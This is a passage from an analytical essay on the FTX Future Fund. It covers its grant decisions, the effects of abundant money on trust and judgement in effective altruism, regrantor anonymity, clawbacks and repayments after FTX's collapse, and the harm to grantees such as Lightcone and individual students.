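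Unexplained rejections hurt applicants who planned to try again. Vincent van der Holst wrote under Linch's post that his team had spent about 50 hours on proposals to effective altruist funders and received around four rejections without a reason. He intended to apply again, and thought an explanation might have led him to improve the proposal or give up, either of which would have saved the funders time. Charles He then told him bluntly that his public pitch was really bad. Van der Holst thanked him and offered to send more material. One polite reply doesn't prove that angry ones are rare, but funders tend to overlook such replies when they weigh the risks of giving feedback.

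The fund's decisions could also damage an established organisation's standing with its supporters. Tee, who advised leaders of effective altruist projects, described organisations that the fund had rejected or given far less than they requested, without saying why. Their supporters then asked the leaders what this meant about the quality of the project and their fitness to run it. The leaders could not answer because they did not know whether the fund disliked the project, doubted them personally or had other priorities. Maxwell had noticed that people who receive no explanation invent their own, and that the theories he heard in effective altruism were mostly very cynical.

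Tee proposed that the fund give more feedback to organisations whose unexplained rejection could do the most harm, and to promising individuals it did not want to discourage. This would have been feasible, though it would have favoured people the funder already knew. Beckstead said the team would reconsider its policy before the next open call, but the fund closed without holding one.

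## What did sudden money do to trust and judgement in the community?

The new money also changed life for existing members of effective altruism. A few years earlier, they had felt uneasy about eating in expensive restaurants because donating the money could do so much good. By April 2022, student groups were buying weekly restaurant dinners to attract people and holding all-expenses-paid retreats. In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, Rosenfeld (2022) thought most of this spending was probably worthwhile but worried about how it looked to others (optics) and how it affected people's beliefs (epistemics).

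### How the spending looked

Several people had asked Rosenfeld whether his transatlantic flights to a conference were a good use of the movement's money. Others doubted that sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend could be the most effective way to spend it. He answered these objections more often than the usual ones, such as whether anyone can really compare charities, and some came from committed members. He feared that the movement would put off the people who cared most about avoiding waste, and that a single extravagant project could attract headlines even if most funders were careful.

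The contrast with global health made the spending harder to defend. Newcomers heard that the movement had more money than it could use well while people were still dying of malaria. Rosenfeld wanted members to remember that every $5,000 or so spent on speculative longtermist projects could statistically have saved a life.

Some readers had the opposite reaction. One, evhub, had doubted the movement's sincerity early on because it was reluctant to spend on retreats and salaries even when the benefits seemed to outweigh the costs. Ben West said more job candidates had asked him why the pay wasn't far above market rates than had asked why it was so high. Ryan Carey added that a frugal movement attracts frugal members, so insiders probably overestimate how many outsiders dislike spending.

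Benjamin Todd argued in the comments that frugality had worked as a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, and that the movement now needed a replacement. He didn't entirely regret losing it, because it had also discouraged obviously worthwhile purchases, such as a larger table at a student fair, and had filtered out people with dependants or from poor families. He suggested other signals, including giving away at least 10% of one's income, but admitted it was difficult to find one that was both hard to fake and easy to explain.

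MacAskill reasoned similarly in his May essay. He would take seriously the moral commitment of someone who lived on rice and beans and gave away part of their income, whereas someone flying business class might or might not be sincere. He also praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Corolla. These habits turned out to be a terrible guide to Bankman-Fried's honesty. Even if they had proved that he sincerely wanted to give his fortune away, they could not have revealed how he was making it.

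Rosenfeld had feared that extravagance would damage the movement's reputation, but that reputation may have done more harm by making FTX look trustworthy. After the collapse, MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that some of the company's goodwill had come from its association with ideas he had promoted, and that he was ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud".

Data on how people felt about the spending is limited. The organisers of a Harvard retreat in spring 2022 asked participants how uncomfortable the spending had made them, on a scale from 1 to 10. The 18 people who answered gave an average of 3.1, and the most common answer was 1. One person gave a 9 but praised the planning and suggested adding daily Covid tests, so they may have read the scale backwards. If so, the average falls to about 2.7. But everyone surveyed had accepted a free retreat, so the survey probably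 missed people who found the idea distasteful.

### How money could bend beliefs

Rosenfeld also worried that people would stop thinking critically about ideas that benefited them. He asked readers to imagine a first-year student who reads a free copy of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. If the student starts a longtermist group, organisations in the movement will pay for their time, fly them to conferences and cover almost anything else they need. Rosenfeld doubted that the student would question longtermism for long, or leave if they were not quite sure about it. He had met several group organisers who were unconvinced by longtermism but followed the money anyway.

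This student might honestly believe every word, unlike the insincere applicants other writers feared. Rosenfeld compared the student to friends at Goldman Sachs who told him they worked there to improve the world. He cited psychology studies in which financial incentives changed people's moral judgements and people examined evidence against their views more harshly than evidence for them. The risk was especially serious for longtermism because it had the most money of any part of the movement and the weakest feedback from results.

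The mechanism is plausible, but Rosenfeld's examples can't show how common it was. Students might also have moved towards longtermism because they heard good arguments for it at those dinners and retreats. A researcher could have compared paid organisers with similar unpaid ones, before and after the money arrived, but nobody seems to have done so.

MacAskill's argument for spending on recruitment shows how an uncertain benefit can justify almost any expense. Suppose a place on an introductory retreat costs $200. If there is more than a one in 500,000 chance that it inspires someone to earn and donate $100 million, the expected donations exceed the cost. The arithmetic is correct, and MacAskill thought the real chance was far higher. But the same reasoning would justify a $20,000 place if the chance were above one in 5,000, and no organiser could distinguish between those two chances from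 experience. MacAskill did say that a cheaper retreat with the same effect would be better, and that excessive spending could backfire.

He shared both of Rosenfeld's concerns and added three others.

| Possible harm | MacAskill's remedies |
|---|---|
| Apparent extravagance puts off morally serious people | Avoid flippant talk about money and luxurious settings, and celebrate people who make large sacrifices |
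| People believe whatever helps them get funding | Have more independent funders, and encourage research that challenges popular views |
| Rejected applicants become resentful | Explain that the bar is still high and that funders will make mistakes |
| Mediocre projects survive on easy money | Stop funding weaker projects, and praise founders who close them openly |
| A well-meant project does serious damage | Discuss plans with others, respond to criticism and follow the majority view |

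MacAskill thought most worries about extravagance came from avoidable mistakes or exaggerated stories. For example, one organisation received complaints for holding a conference at a very grand venue, which was fairly cheap because a charitable foundation owned it. Better manners and clearer explanations could prevent that sort of trouble, but they would not relieve the pressure on a student whose income depended on agreeing with longtermism.

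His remedy for mediocre projects was also harder to apply to longtermism. He admired No Lean Season, a development charity that closed after a randomised trial found less benefit than its founders had hoped and after it had to end its relationship with a partner organisation. A project to reduce the risk of human extinction will rarely get such a clear result, so its staff can more easily persuade themselves to continue.

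Resentment was a problem by May. Beckstead heard from Tee, the adviser to project leaders, that many people were struggling to understand how merit worked now that so much money had arrived. Tee told clients that merit was only one factor in how others judged their projects and their social standing. But Peter Elam, whose application had failed, still called the programme "awesome" for its ambition, quick decisions and lack of red tape, and hoped other funders would copy it.

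### Habryka's warning about deception

Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone, one of the fund's grantees, thought MacAskill had missed the most serious danger. He feared that more money would create a culture that encouraged people to deceive one another, and would attract newcomers who were more willing to deceive.

In his reply, Habryka compared effective altruism to a start-up. A young company's founders and early employees have little money to compete for, so they can build trust and work out a shared vision. Once the company succeeds, it hires quickly and can no longer easily tell who believes in the vision and who wants a share of the profits. It then gradually uses up the trust it built earlier. Habryka thought the movement had reached this second stage. He wrote that by the following year, nobody could assume that a stranger at one of its conferences was there for the cause.

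Habryka predicted that within five years many of the movement's leaders would each have someone whose full-time job was to work out how to get money, power or status from them. This person would study the leader's preferences, draft proposals to suit them and plan how to start a conversation at a party. He had seen something similar around famous billionaires. Academics in competitive fields had also told him that between a quarter and three-quarters of their lunchtime conversations were about impressing committees and getting jobs. He worried about a "market for lemons", in which sellers of good products leave because buyers can't recognise quality.

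One reader saw nothing wrong with applicants studying funders so closely, arguing that a global health charity that wants a recommendation from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, should spend a lot of time learning what GiveWell requires and adapt its work to match. This is a good reply when the funder asks for evidence that is hard to fake. But the reader acknowledged that longtermist funders often lacked such evidence and relied more on whether applicants shared their values, which are much easier to imitate.

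Habryka also worried that he had started asking which plans could absorb all this money instead of which were most likely to succeed. The Future Fund had encouraged the first question by asking applicants how much they could spend at their maximum scale. Abundant money could distort judgement in this way even if nobody lied. Habryka tentatively concluded that expanding so fast was not worth it, though he saw some hope in using money to bring far more talented people to these problems.

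### Who could afford to criticise the funders?

A movement that depends on a few funders may hear less criticism of them. Rosenfeld thought grant recipients would find it harder to publish an article like his because they benefited from the system, might look hypocritical, and might feel they were betraying their funders. He wanted funders to say clearly that grants did not depend on agreement.

Such a promise is hard to verify. Another member, writing about Open Philanthropy, imagined an employee who takes offence at someone's post, says nothing and later declines to fund that person, who never finds out why. People therefore have reason to be careful about what they publish even if no funder behaves this way, and outsiders cannot count the articles people decide not to write.

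*Why People Use Burner Accounts*, published anonymously, objected to how closely funders and grantees lived and worked together. It pointed to Constellation, a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area that hosted staff from both Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. Five of the other organisations there had received Future Fund grants: the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for Effective Altruism, AI Impacts, the Atlas Fellowship and Lightcone. Sharing an office gives grantees easy access to funders and makes public criticism more awkward, since critics may work alongside the people they criticise, but it is not evidence that a grant was corrupt.

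Even so, people criticised the spending constantly. Rosenfeld's post was very popular on the movement's online forum, and MacAskill counted three to five of the forum's ten most upvoted posts as critical or at least self-critical. One regrant funded $100,000 in prizes for critiques of effective altruism. *The FTX Future Fund needs to slow its charitable spending way down* (Klee, 2022) appeared on 30 September, six weeks before the bankruptcy.

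Most of these critics asked how the movement was spending its money and said much less about the donor. In May, Peter Wildeford asked Beckstead whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name, because a scandal at the company could damage effective altruism. Nobody from the fund replied, and in late September his comment was only eighth of the 16 main comments on the page. His question received little attention until FTX collapsed. People may have avoided the subject because they relied on FTX's money, or because they had no evidence of wrongdoing.

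Max Roser, the director of Our World in Data, told Fortune that its trustees had refused the fund's offer of money. An independent board can refuse money more easily than a student or a new organisation with no other source of income.

### Would more funders have helped?

While the fund's applicants were getting their decisions, *Issues with centralised grantmaking* argued that it was absurd to expect any grantmaker to identify every good project. With more independent funders, applicants could try another if one misjudged them, and critics would have less to fear from offending any one funder.

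But having more funders also creates more chances for a harmful grant. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides what happens. If ten funders independently consider a harmful project and each has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. MacAskill also described a "bureaucrat's curse", in which everyone has a veto. By the same arithmetic, if each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will block it.

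The Future Fund tried to avoid both problems by letting many regrantors propose grants while its staff kept a veto. A former regrantor called this the biggest push to decentralise funding in the movement's history. Critics replied that a handful of people still controlled the money. One grant recommender, who had no budget, said the fund approved 11 of their 21 suggestions but only 32% of the money they recommended. One person approached by a regrantor about a grant thought the regrantor was mostly trying to guess what the staff would accept.

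The programme allowed more people to find projects and start conversations about funding. These people, particularly the recommenders, had less independence than one might expect from their number, and they had no say in the decision to spend most of FTX's donations on longtermism. An unusual project had many more possible advocates than before, but it still had to pass review by the same small team.

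### Should the regrantors have been anonymous?

Soon after the launch, Brian Tan asked Beckstead and Aschenbrenner (who posted as leopold) whether they would name the first 21 regrantors. Aschenbrenner said they had no plans to. In July another reader, quinn, wanted to look up the email addresses of all regrantors interested in a particular field. Jeff Kaufman replied that people seeking grants would overwhelm the regrantors, and that the fund had chosen them to use what they already knew about people and projects near them.

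Gavin had warned that people might tailor proposals to one regrantor's tastes. Gavin also thought publicity would be maddening in a movement where friends are often colleagues, because regrantors would have to wonder whether each new acquaintance was after money. Gavin would probably have declined to be a regrantor under those conditions. Linch doubted that this was clearly worse than other unequal relationships in the movement, where people already sought jobs, advice and introductions from one another. Gavin guessed that it was worse, because listening to applicants would be a regrantor's explicit job.

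But secrecy favours people with the right contacts. Manifold, for example, learned that it knew a regrantor when a reviewer of its earlier application to the Long-Term Future Fund revealed his role and offered to lead its first investment round. He proposed investing $250,000, and another $750,000 if Manifold raised the same amount elsewhere. That condition was a sensible check on his judgement, so this was hardly favouritism. Still, a company with an equally good idea and no such contact would not have known whom to ask.

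Gavin recognised the risks of nepotism and of people wasting time socialising in the Bay Area in the hope of meeting funders. In October, Carson Jones asked whether people seeking money were allowed to approach regrantors, and guessed from the secrecy that they weren't. Nobody answered. Some of the many regrantors who had made no grants by mid-June might have found projects if strangers had been able to reach them.

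The fund could have protected regrantors without hiding them completely. Gavin suggested that regrantors publish anonymous descriptions of what they wanted to fund, each with an application form. Strangers could then have applied without knowing whom to flatter, though they could still have tailored their proposals to the description. Outsiders still couldn't have checked whether regrantors favoured their friends, since that requires the regrantor's name beside each grant. Manifund, whose later regranting programme followed the Future Fund's, publishes the regrantor's name and reasons with every grant.

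This disagreement is partly about timing. Applicants can use a regrantor's name to seek favours before a decision, but the public needs the name mainly to judge the decision afterwards. Had the Future Fund named its regrantors when their budgets expired, it would have spared them most of the flattery during the trial while allowing some scrutiny. But a regrantor who expected a second budget would have lost that protection.

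### What people gained

Some of the same cultural changes also helped people. Rosenfeld pointed out that paying student organisers opened the work to people who could not afford to do it for free. A movement that expects its members to live cheaply and volunteer will mostly recruit people without debts or families to support.

The money also made some people more willing to act. Beckstead and colleagues thought it was healthier for members to ask what they could start, or whom they could recruit, than to keep debating what effective altruism should do. One regrantor said their first grant had led someone from the start-up world to create a non-profit. Another had begun encouraging people to start projects or change careers, even when a different funder would suit them better. A third said the role had made it easier to "overcome learned helplessness".

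This is selected testimony from paid regrantors, but it describes a benefit that the grant totals leave out, since people who have learned to start things may continue without the budget. But confidence is only useful with good judgement, and reports of greater ambition don't show whether someone has it, because a regrantor who feels more capable and a student who stops questioning a well-funded idea may both call themselves more ambitious.

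### How much of this did the Future Fund cause?

The Future Fund did not pay for most of what Rosenfeld described. It had been open for only six weeks when he published his post, and had just fully launched its regranting programme. Beckstead wrote in May that the fund had done little community-building, all of it very recent, and that as far as he could tell it was not the main funder of most of the spending under discussion. The Bahamas visitor programme that Rosenfeld mentioned may have been more closely tied to FTX, which had its headquarters there.

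By mid-June, Beckstead's statement was out of date, because the fund had committed more to effective altruism projects than to AI or biological risk. Its large grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism supported conferences and student groups of the kind Rosenfeld had described. Critics in April were wrong to blame the fund for those activities, but it soon became a major funder of them.

The fund could also change how applicants, students and organisation leaders behaved before it paid them, by saying it might spend $1 billion. One reader of Beckstead's post thought stories of free spending had spread partly because so many people at conferences were grantees, and partly because community members confused the Future Fund's grants with those of other funders. Rejected applicants were probably less visible at those conferences.

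### What the surveys found

Nearly all the evidence about trust and judgement is testimony. One reader criticised Rosenfeld for linking to only two blog posts to support his claim that "many" members felt uncomfortable. The reader asked for a careful survey of members, newcomers and outsiders. The closest substitute is a general question in *EA Survey 2022*, where people rated their satisfaction with the community on a scale of up to 10.

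| Who answered | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Respondents in 2020 | 7.26 |
| All respondents in 2022 | 7.16 |
| Those who answered in 2022 after the FTX crisis | 6.95 |

The later answers lowered the 2022 average, so people who responded before the crisis must have averaged more than 7.16. Their satisfaction was less than 0.1 below the 2020 level, if it had fallen at all. This is evidence against widespread discontent over the spending. It is much weaker evidence about judgement, because people can be happy in a community whose funding is distorting their beliefs. The survey would also have missed many people who left in disgust or never joined.

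The collapse had a clearer effect. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found a small but significant fall in satisfaction, and about half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the community, its leaders or the organisations that support it. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* found that satisfaction had fallen further a year later, from 6.99 at the end of 2022 to 6.77.

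FTX failed six months after Habryka made his five-year prediction, so the money disappeared before anyone could test the prediction. The debate then moved from the effects of abundant money to the fraud. In January 2023, joshcmorrison argued in *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* that FTX would probably not have existed without effective altruist institutions, and that those institutions might therefore share responsibility for about $8 billion in economic damage.

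Some earlier habits continued after the money was gone. In early 2024 a blogger still complained that parts of the movement had confused doing good with travel, adventure and meeting famous people. As donations from AI company shareholders approached, another member recalled that in 2022 the movement had barely started to discuss how abundant money affects a community built on trust. Some who replied were more worried about the new donors' conflicts of interest.

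## What did it cost when the money stopped?

The Future Fund's team resigned as FTX collapsed. In their letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that they doubted the legitimacy of the business behind the fund. They thought many of the grants the fund had promised would probably go unpaid. Fortune (2022) dated the resignation to Thursday 10 November, and Reuters to the 11th, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy.

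The letter gave no total, and the best estimate is still Bloomberg News's figure of $90 million, about half of what the fund had promised. The five people who signed the letter no longer worked for the fund, so they could do little more than set up a shared email address and offer to answer grantees' questions.

### Two students with similar grants

Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting a $158,000 grant from the fund. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reported that the money had not arrived by November, but he thought it would come in time for his first bill. After FTX failed, his college gave him until 31 January to find another source. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

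His fees and living costs came to about £45,000 a year, so the grant would have covered almost three of his four years. A rejection would probably have hurt him less than the broken promise did, because he could have applied for other scholarships before moving to Cambridge, or taken a job.

A student in the United States, by contrast, had received more than $150,000 and was trying to give it back, partly because FTX's bankruptcy lawyers might demand it anyway. The student told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had probably received between $10,000 and $50,000. That guess looks high, since the fund had made only 119 grants of less than $50,000 by mid-June, and not all of them went to students. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000, based on the fund's announcements.

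Organisations with other donors coped better because they had resources that a doctoral student does not. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, had a grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, which was separate from the Future Fund. Fortune reported that when the foundation put the payments due in 2023 and 2024 on hold, ProPublica's leaders told staff they would pay for the work from other resources.

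### How can a bankrupt company take back a gift?

When a company goes bankrupt, new managers and lawyers take over what is left, known as its estate, and divide it among the people the company owed. FTX owed its customers billions of dollars. Any money it gave away before failing could not be used to repay them, so US law lets the estate recover, or "claw back", some earlier payments, even from people who did nothing wrong.

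Several time limits apply.

| Rule | Time limit | Dates for FTX |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that favoured one creditor over others | 90 days before bankruptcy | Since 13 August 2022 |
| Fraudulent transfers, federal law | Two years before bankruptcy | Since 11 November 2020 |
| Fraudulent transfers, many state laws | Often four years | Since about November 2018 |
| Deadline for the estate to sue | Two years after bankruptcy | November 2024 |

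For gifts, the rules on fraudulent transfers matter more than the 90-day rule that news reports often mentioned, which mainly concerns companies that repay favoured creditors just before they fail. An estate can recover a payment if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A donor normally gets nothing of financial value for a gift. Because the Future Fund existed for less than nine months, every grant it paid fell within the two-year limit.

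Grantees could not defend themselves just by showing they had spent the money as agreed. A 1998 US law protects some charitable gifts made by individuals, but it does not cover gifts from companies or gifts made with intent to defraud creditors. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone was facing a lawsuit, wrote that extending the law to companies and foundations would have been a substantial improvement.

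A reader replying to Habryka doubted that this would have helped Lightcone, because of the exception for fraud. The reader also worried that, under strong protection, a company that knew it was about to fail could give a fortune to its favourite charities and leave its creditors with nothing. Charities had at least got some good out of FTX's money, while its victims had got none. The reader suggested that protection for large corporate gifts might depend on the donor having acceptable audited accounts, which would give charities a reason to ask for them before taking the money.

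### Who paid the money back?

In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked everyone who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and warned that they might sue. Two months later the lawyer Mark Felger told Howcroft that about a dozen of the fund's grantees, whose grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and he expected many to wait and see.

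The estate's lawyers worked through a list of more than 1,200 donations by FTX's companies, starting with the largest, and concluded that the smallest were not worth pursuing. By May 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them. This account comes from the passage on charities in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), which reviewed the estate's investigations for the bankruptcy court. Molly, who posted updates on the case for Open Philanthropy's legal team, quoted the passage.

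The lawyers had reason to think small grants might not be worth recovering. At $1,000 an hour, 20 hours of a lawyer's time would cost as much as a $20,000 grant. But nobody outside the estate knew where the cut-off was, and Molly knew of many people with grants of less than $50,000 who had received letters demanding the money. A student who has spent a stipend on rent can't easily tell whether the sender will pursue the demand or drop it.

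Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, made the largest known repayment by a grantee. Its American arm paid about $22.5 million and its British arm about $4.2 million. Together, this was everything they had received from FTX in 2022. In return for the American payment, the FTX estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. A reader of Habryka's post on the settlement thought the charity probably had no workable defence for keeping the 2022 money but a much stronger case for keeping the 2018 money, some of which was more than four years old when FTX failed.

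The $70 million probably includes this settlement. If so, Effective Ventures paid well over a third of the total, and the other non-profits paid less than $900,000 each on average.

The settlement also changed how the movement was organised. Effective Ventures announced that it would turn its projects, including 80,000 Hours, into independent organisations over one or two years. Sharing a legal entity had made new projects easier to launch, but it also meant a claim over one project's grant could threaten the rest. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud.

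Other recipients reached a variety of outcomes:

- The Alignment Research Center had received $1.25 million. ARC wrote that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors, and returned it in 2024.
- BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, returned all of its FTX money after settlement proceedings.
- Stanford University decided in September 2023 to return $5.5 million in gifts, according to Digital Money Box's *FTX Lawsuit Prompts Stanford University to Return $5.5 Million in Gifts*.
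- ProPublica agreed in November 2023 to return its grant, having waited until it was clear who should receive the money.
- The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for help in getting information about it, as PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported. It is unclear how that inquiry ended.

### Lightcone's lawsuit

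Lightcone had received around $4 million in grants and spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed. It ran out of money in early 2023. When the estate got in touch that year, Habryka interviewed bankruptcy lawyers for months, and as he recalled, they all advised him to wait before replying. He later thought this advice was a mistake. He also asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay FTX's creditors, but it refused.

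Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000, or 17.5 cents for each dollar of its grants. Habryka wrote that the estate rejected this without a counter-offer and then sued. The estate also claimed a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid for a property purchase. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned the deposit and that the company that handled the sale still held it.

The two sides settled for $1.7 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, advanced the money. Tallinn expects to give Lightcone only half of what his advisers recommend until Lightcone has made up $1.29 million of the advance. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, legal fees came to another 15% of the original grants, about $600,000, and the dispute took most of Habryka's energy for a year.

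Lightcone therefore lost about $2.3 million because of $4 million in grants that it had already spent on the work FTX wanted. It still gave up a smaller share than Effective Ventures or ARC, which repaid their 2022 money almost in full. The estate could not collect money that Lightcone did not have, so a grantee that spent quickly repaid less than one that had been careful. This creates an unfortunate incentive to spend quickly, though a year of litigation would deter most charities from acting on it.

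### How the remaining cases ended

The estate filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days in November 2024, just before its deadline. Several were against non-profits and political committees, according to White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry. The outcomes of the suits against non-profits are hard to trace.

The estate does not seem to have obtained an extension, so most American grantees who had neither been sued by the deadline nor agreed to extend it were probably safe, after two years of uncertainty. Grantees abroad may be open to lawsuits for longer under their own countries' laws, though the estate has little reason to hire foreign lawyers over a small grant.

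By then, FTX's customers were clearly going to recover much more than anyone had expected. In May 2024, Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024) quoted a New York Times report on the estate's repayment plans. Under those plans, customers would get back what their accounts had been worth when FTX failed, but little of the later rise in the price of bitcoin. The estate had sold about two-thirds of FTX's shares in Anthropic for $884 million, more than twelve times what it had collected from non-profits.

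The repayments from charities were therefore a small part of the money recovered. The charities weren't necessarily wrong to pay, since in 2023 nobody could be sure that the other assets would cover the losses. ARC had said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got all their money back, but it returned its grant anyway.

### Emergency money from a funder in retreat

Five days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist community-building. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (Stern, 2022) listed three groups who could apply: people whom the Future Fund had not fully paid, people who wanted to set their money aside for FTX's creditors, and people whose funding had suffered in some other way. Open Philanthropy promised to answer the most urgent requests first and invited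 other donors to help if they could give at least $250,000.

Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace the lost grants. Stern wrote that it would judge applications by its usual standard of cost-effectiveness, which it expected to rise, and that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. It would, however, give some weight to stability and continuity. This was a sensible policy for a funder that thought some of the Future Fund's grants had been poor, but it meant that a grantee could lose a promised grant, apply for emergency help and then be rejected because the standard had risen.

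Open Philanthropy was also short of money by its own standards, so it paused most new longtermist commitments that month and resumed them in early 2023 with a higher bar for funding. The field lost its second-largest funder while its largest was cutting back.

Lightcone Infrastructure's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, even with help from individual donors. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, each gave it $1 million, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

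### More people, less money

A funding boom that ends suddenly can leave the people in a field worse off than if it had never happened. In an invented example, a field has $100 million a year, enough to employ 500 people at $200,000 each. A new funder doubles the money, and another 500 people join. Then the new funder fails and the old one cuts its giving by a fifth. The remaining $80 million can employ 400 people, but 1,000 now want the jobs. The original 500 have to compete with the newcomers for fewer jobs than before, even though the new funder never paid them.

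Something like this happened to longtermist work after 2022. Applications to the older Long-Term Future Fund had grown quickly during the boom. In 2023 the fund received unusually many good applications and had unusually little money, so it raised its bar and accepted a smaller share. The Future Fund doesn't explain all of this, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in the same month that FTX failed, got many people interested in AI safety.

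The people most exposed were those who had given up other options to take a grant. The Future Fund had looked for people who would change careers or start organisations if someone paid them, such as the law student who took a grant over an offer from a law firm. A grant of six or twelve months makes sense for such a person only if there is a fair chance of more money afterwards, as there was in 2022. A year later, the same person might have had half-finished research, no employer and several hundred rivals for the next grant.

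Funders could have supported more people with the same money by making shorter grants, but someone with three months of funding has to start looking for the next job almost immediately, and a new organisation cannot hire anyone on a three-month budget.

Established organisations also made plans that depended on the boom. FTX encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so Habryka did not design its new conference campus in Berkeley to break even. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it and took on interest payments of $1 million a year. In 2024 the campus earned $1.8 million instead of the $1 million he had projected, but upkeep also cost $800,000 more than planned. Lightcone still needed donors to cover the $800,000 gap he had forecast, but the boom that had made the plan look safe was over.

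The field gained something from the extra people. In the invented example, funders can choose the best 400 out of 1,000, so the work they fund may be better than it was before the boom. Some of the other 600 will find useful jobs elsewhere and keep what they learned. But a donor who counts these benefits should also count the harm to the people left without funding, most of whom had no way to judge how long the money would last.

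### Fraud, a fragile fortune or haste?

Some of this harm could have happened without the fraud. If FTX had been an honest company but still lost most of its value, the Future Fund would have broken many of the same promises. Much would have depended on whether the donor had set aside a reserve of cash in an independent charity, large enough to cover every grant the fund had promised.

| | Grants already paid | Grants promised but not yet paid |
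|---|---|---|
| Fraud without a reserve, as in 2022 | Open to clawback | Largely lost |
| Fraud with a reserve | Open to clawback | The estate would probably pursue the reserve |
| Honest crash without a reserve | Mostly safe | Largely lost |
| Honest crash with a reserve | Mostly safe | Paid |

"Mostly safe" assumes that the donor could still pay its debts when it made the gifts. If so, the fraud caused the clawbacks, the legal fees and the moral worry about keeping stolen money. But Kettnaker would have lost his place even if the crash had involved no fraud.

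One comment under the Beckstead and colleagues letter bears on whether grantees could have seen the fraud coming. The commenter summarised what former employees of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had said about its first months. They had worried about huge risks, poor safeguards on moving money and a failure to separate investors' money from the firm's own. One former employee disputed other parts of the summary but thought this part came closest to the truth.

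These warnings did not spread well. Another commenter had asked leaders of the movement about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and heard that people had left Alameda on bad terms, but nothing about its financial controls. Habryka had heard from almost everyone he asked that Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people, though none of them expected large-scale fraud. Many feared that Bankman-Fried would retaliate if he learned who had spoken.

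Habryka accepted the fund's money anyway. He thought it was acceptable to take money from people he considered immoral, and that doing so left other funders with more to spend elsewhere. But he chose a different lender for the property purchase because he did not want a long entanglement with FTX, which probably saved Lightcone from a much larger claim. A reader suggested that grantees in his position should state their doubts publicly when they accept a grant, so that nobody mistakes acceptance for endorsement. This is a good idea, but a small organisation would need some courage to try it with its main funder.

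The fund's name made its association with FTX harder to escape. When Peter Wildeford asked about the name in May 2022, he assumed that FTX wanted its charity to improve the company's reputation, and reasoned that a scandal at the company could also hurt the charity's. He added that he liked FTX and could see reasons to keep the name. The day FTX filed for bankruptcy, he replied under Beckstead's post that it was "so sad" his question had gone unanswered.

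A neutral name would have spared grantees some embarrassment and given FTX less goodwill by association. It would not have prevented any unpaid grants or clawbacks, because both depended on where the money came from. Wildeford had identified a real risk to the movement's reputation, but the financial risk to grantees was larger and received even less discussion.

That financial risk came from relying on one volatile fortune. The Future Fund never disclosed an endowment, and the unpaid grants suggest that it had not set aside enough to cover its promises. It could have promised only the cash it already held, and any donor whose fortune is in one company's shares can do the same. The fund would have grown more slowly, but Kettnaker would have known whether his grant was funded before he moved to Cambridge.

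Having more funders would have helped only if they didn't all lose money at the same time. Technology shares and cryptocurrency both fell in 2022, so Open Philanthropy was less able to rescue the Future Fund's grantees just when they needed it. Lightcone had three large funders and still lost two within about two years. It lost one to bankruptcy and the other, Open Philanthropy, because that funder's main donor no longer wanted to support that kind of work.

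Speed is harder to blame. More time on each application would not have exposed the fraud, since the reviewers were studying the grantees and not the donor. A slower fund would have promised less by November and left fewer people without money they were expecting, but it would also have paid for less work. For some grantees the fund was too slow, because it had approved their grants but not yet sent the money. Quicker payment would have protected them in a collapse that didn't involve fraud, as long as the donor was still solvent when it paid. In a fraud, it would have put Kettnaker in the same position as the American student, with the money in his account and the need to find a lawyer.

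## What happened when other funders tried to move quickly?

Fast Grants, which partly inspired the Future Fund, began two years before it and gave away tens of millions of dollars for Covid-19 research with four part-time staff. After 2022, several smaller programmes tried to improve on the Future Fund's methods, while Open Philanthropy took the more usual approach of hiring people.

### Fast Grants

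Tyler Cowen started Fast Grants in April 2020 with Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu. They had learned that leading coronavirus researchers were still waiting to hear whether they could redirect their existing grants to the new virus. The founders launched the programme about ten days after having the idea, and later described its rules in the online magazine Future (2021):

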